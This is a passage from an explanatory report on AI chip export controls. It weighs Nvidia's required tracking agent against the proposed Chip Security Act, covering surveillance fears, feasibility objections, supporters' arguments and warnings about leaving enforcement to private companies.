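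The case has weakened since Nvidia began requiring the tool and promoting it for BIS audits. A non-US neocloud can still read the agent's code, but it may no longer be able to refuse the agent without losing its chip supply. It also knows that data it provides for maintenance could help a US investigation.

Critics of a legal mandate expect it to damage that trust more. They argue that foreign governments may see compulsory tracking as American surveillance and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer noted that Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and scale, so buyers who need the best chips would have few alternatives for now. The fear of surveillance also depends on what the mechanism collects. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to identify a building and reveals far less than Fleet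 Intelligence's telemetry.

The industry's other objection is that tracking would be expensive and might not work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two trade groups, called the Act's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any law. Changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. But chips that already have suitable signing keys might need only new firmware, which IAPS estimated could take as little as six months.

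The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Nvidia appears to be less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do what the Act requires. He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). More than 100,000 GPUs now run under Fleet Intelligence, so it is hard to argue that large-scale monitoring is infeasible, but that number doesn't show that the location checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

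Supporters of the Act argue that it would help American exporters. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says that BIS must now choose between restricting exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, and approving more exports, which allows more smuggling. With reliable location checks, BIS could approve sales to honest buyers and concentrate on the rest. Broad restrictions such as the November 2026 licence requirement for five countries also hurt honest customers, and those in Malaysia now face the same delays as suspicious ones. The argument is good for smuggling, but BIS also imposed the new rules to stop Chinese companies renting chips remotely, and it would still need to control that even if it knew exactly where the chips were.

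#### McGuire's warning about private enforcement

McGuire wrote on 5 December that the hearings had shown "the risks of outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies". Huang could not, or would not, tell Congress how many Nvidia chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies. McGuire adds that Huang said he couldn't be held accountable for which companies his customers sold Nvidia chips to. A supplier that takes that view may still make its own customers enrol, but it has little reason to look for chips they have resold.

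Nvidia also has a financial reason to be lenient. Under its own requirement, it decides who is exempt, how many missing chips to tolerate and whether to report a refusal to BIS. If it turned away a neocloud that wanted 8,000 GPUs at about $34,000 each, Nvidia or the server makers would lose $272 million in sales. According to Hendrix, Scott asked at the start of the hearing whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Nobody outside Nvidia can currently check whether it enforces its requirement, because it hasn't published the terms.

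The Act would only partly answer McGuire's concern, because companies would still do much of the checking. They, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents as an advantage. But Commerce would set the standard, and a company that concealed a failed check would be breaking the law rather than making a lenient commercial decision.

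Huang told the senators that stopping smuggling would take industry and government "working in partnership", which fits either approach. His written testimony took no position on the Act. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the remote access rules into law, but it made no such request for location checks in its 30 November announcement.
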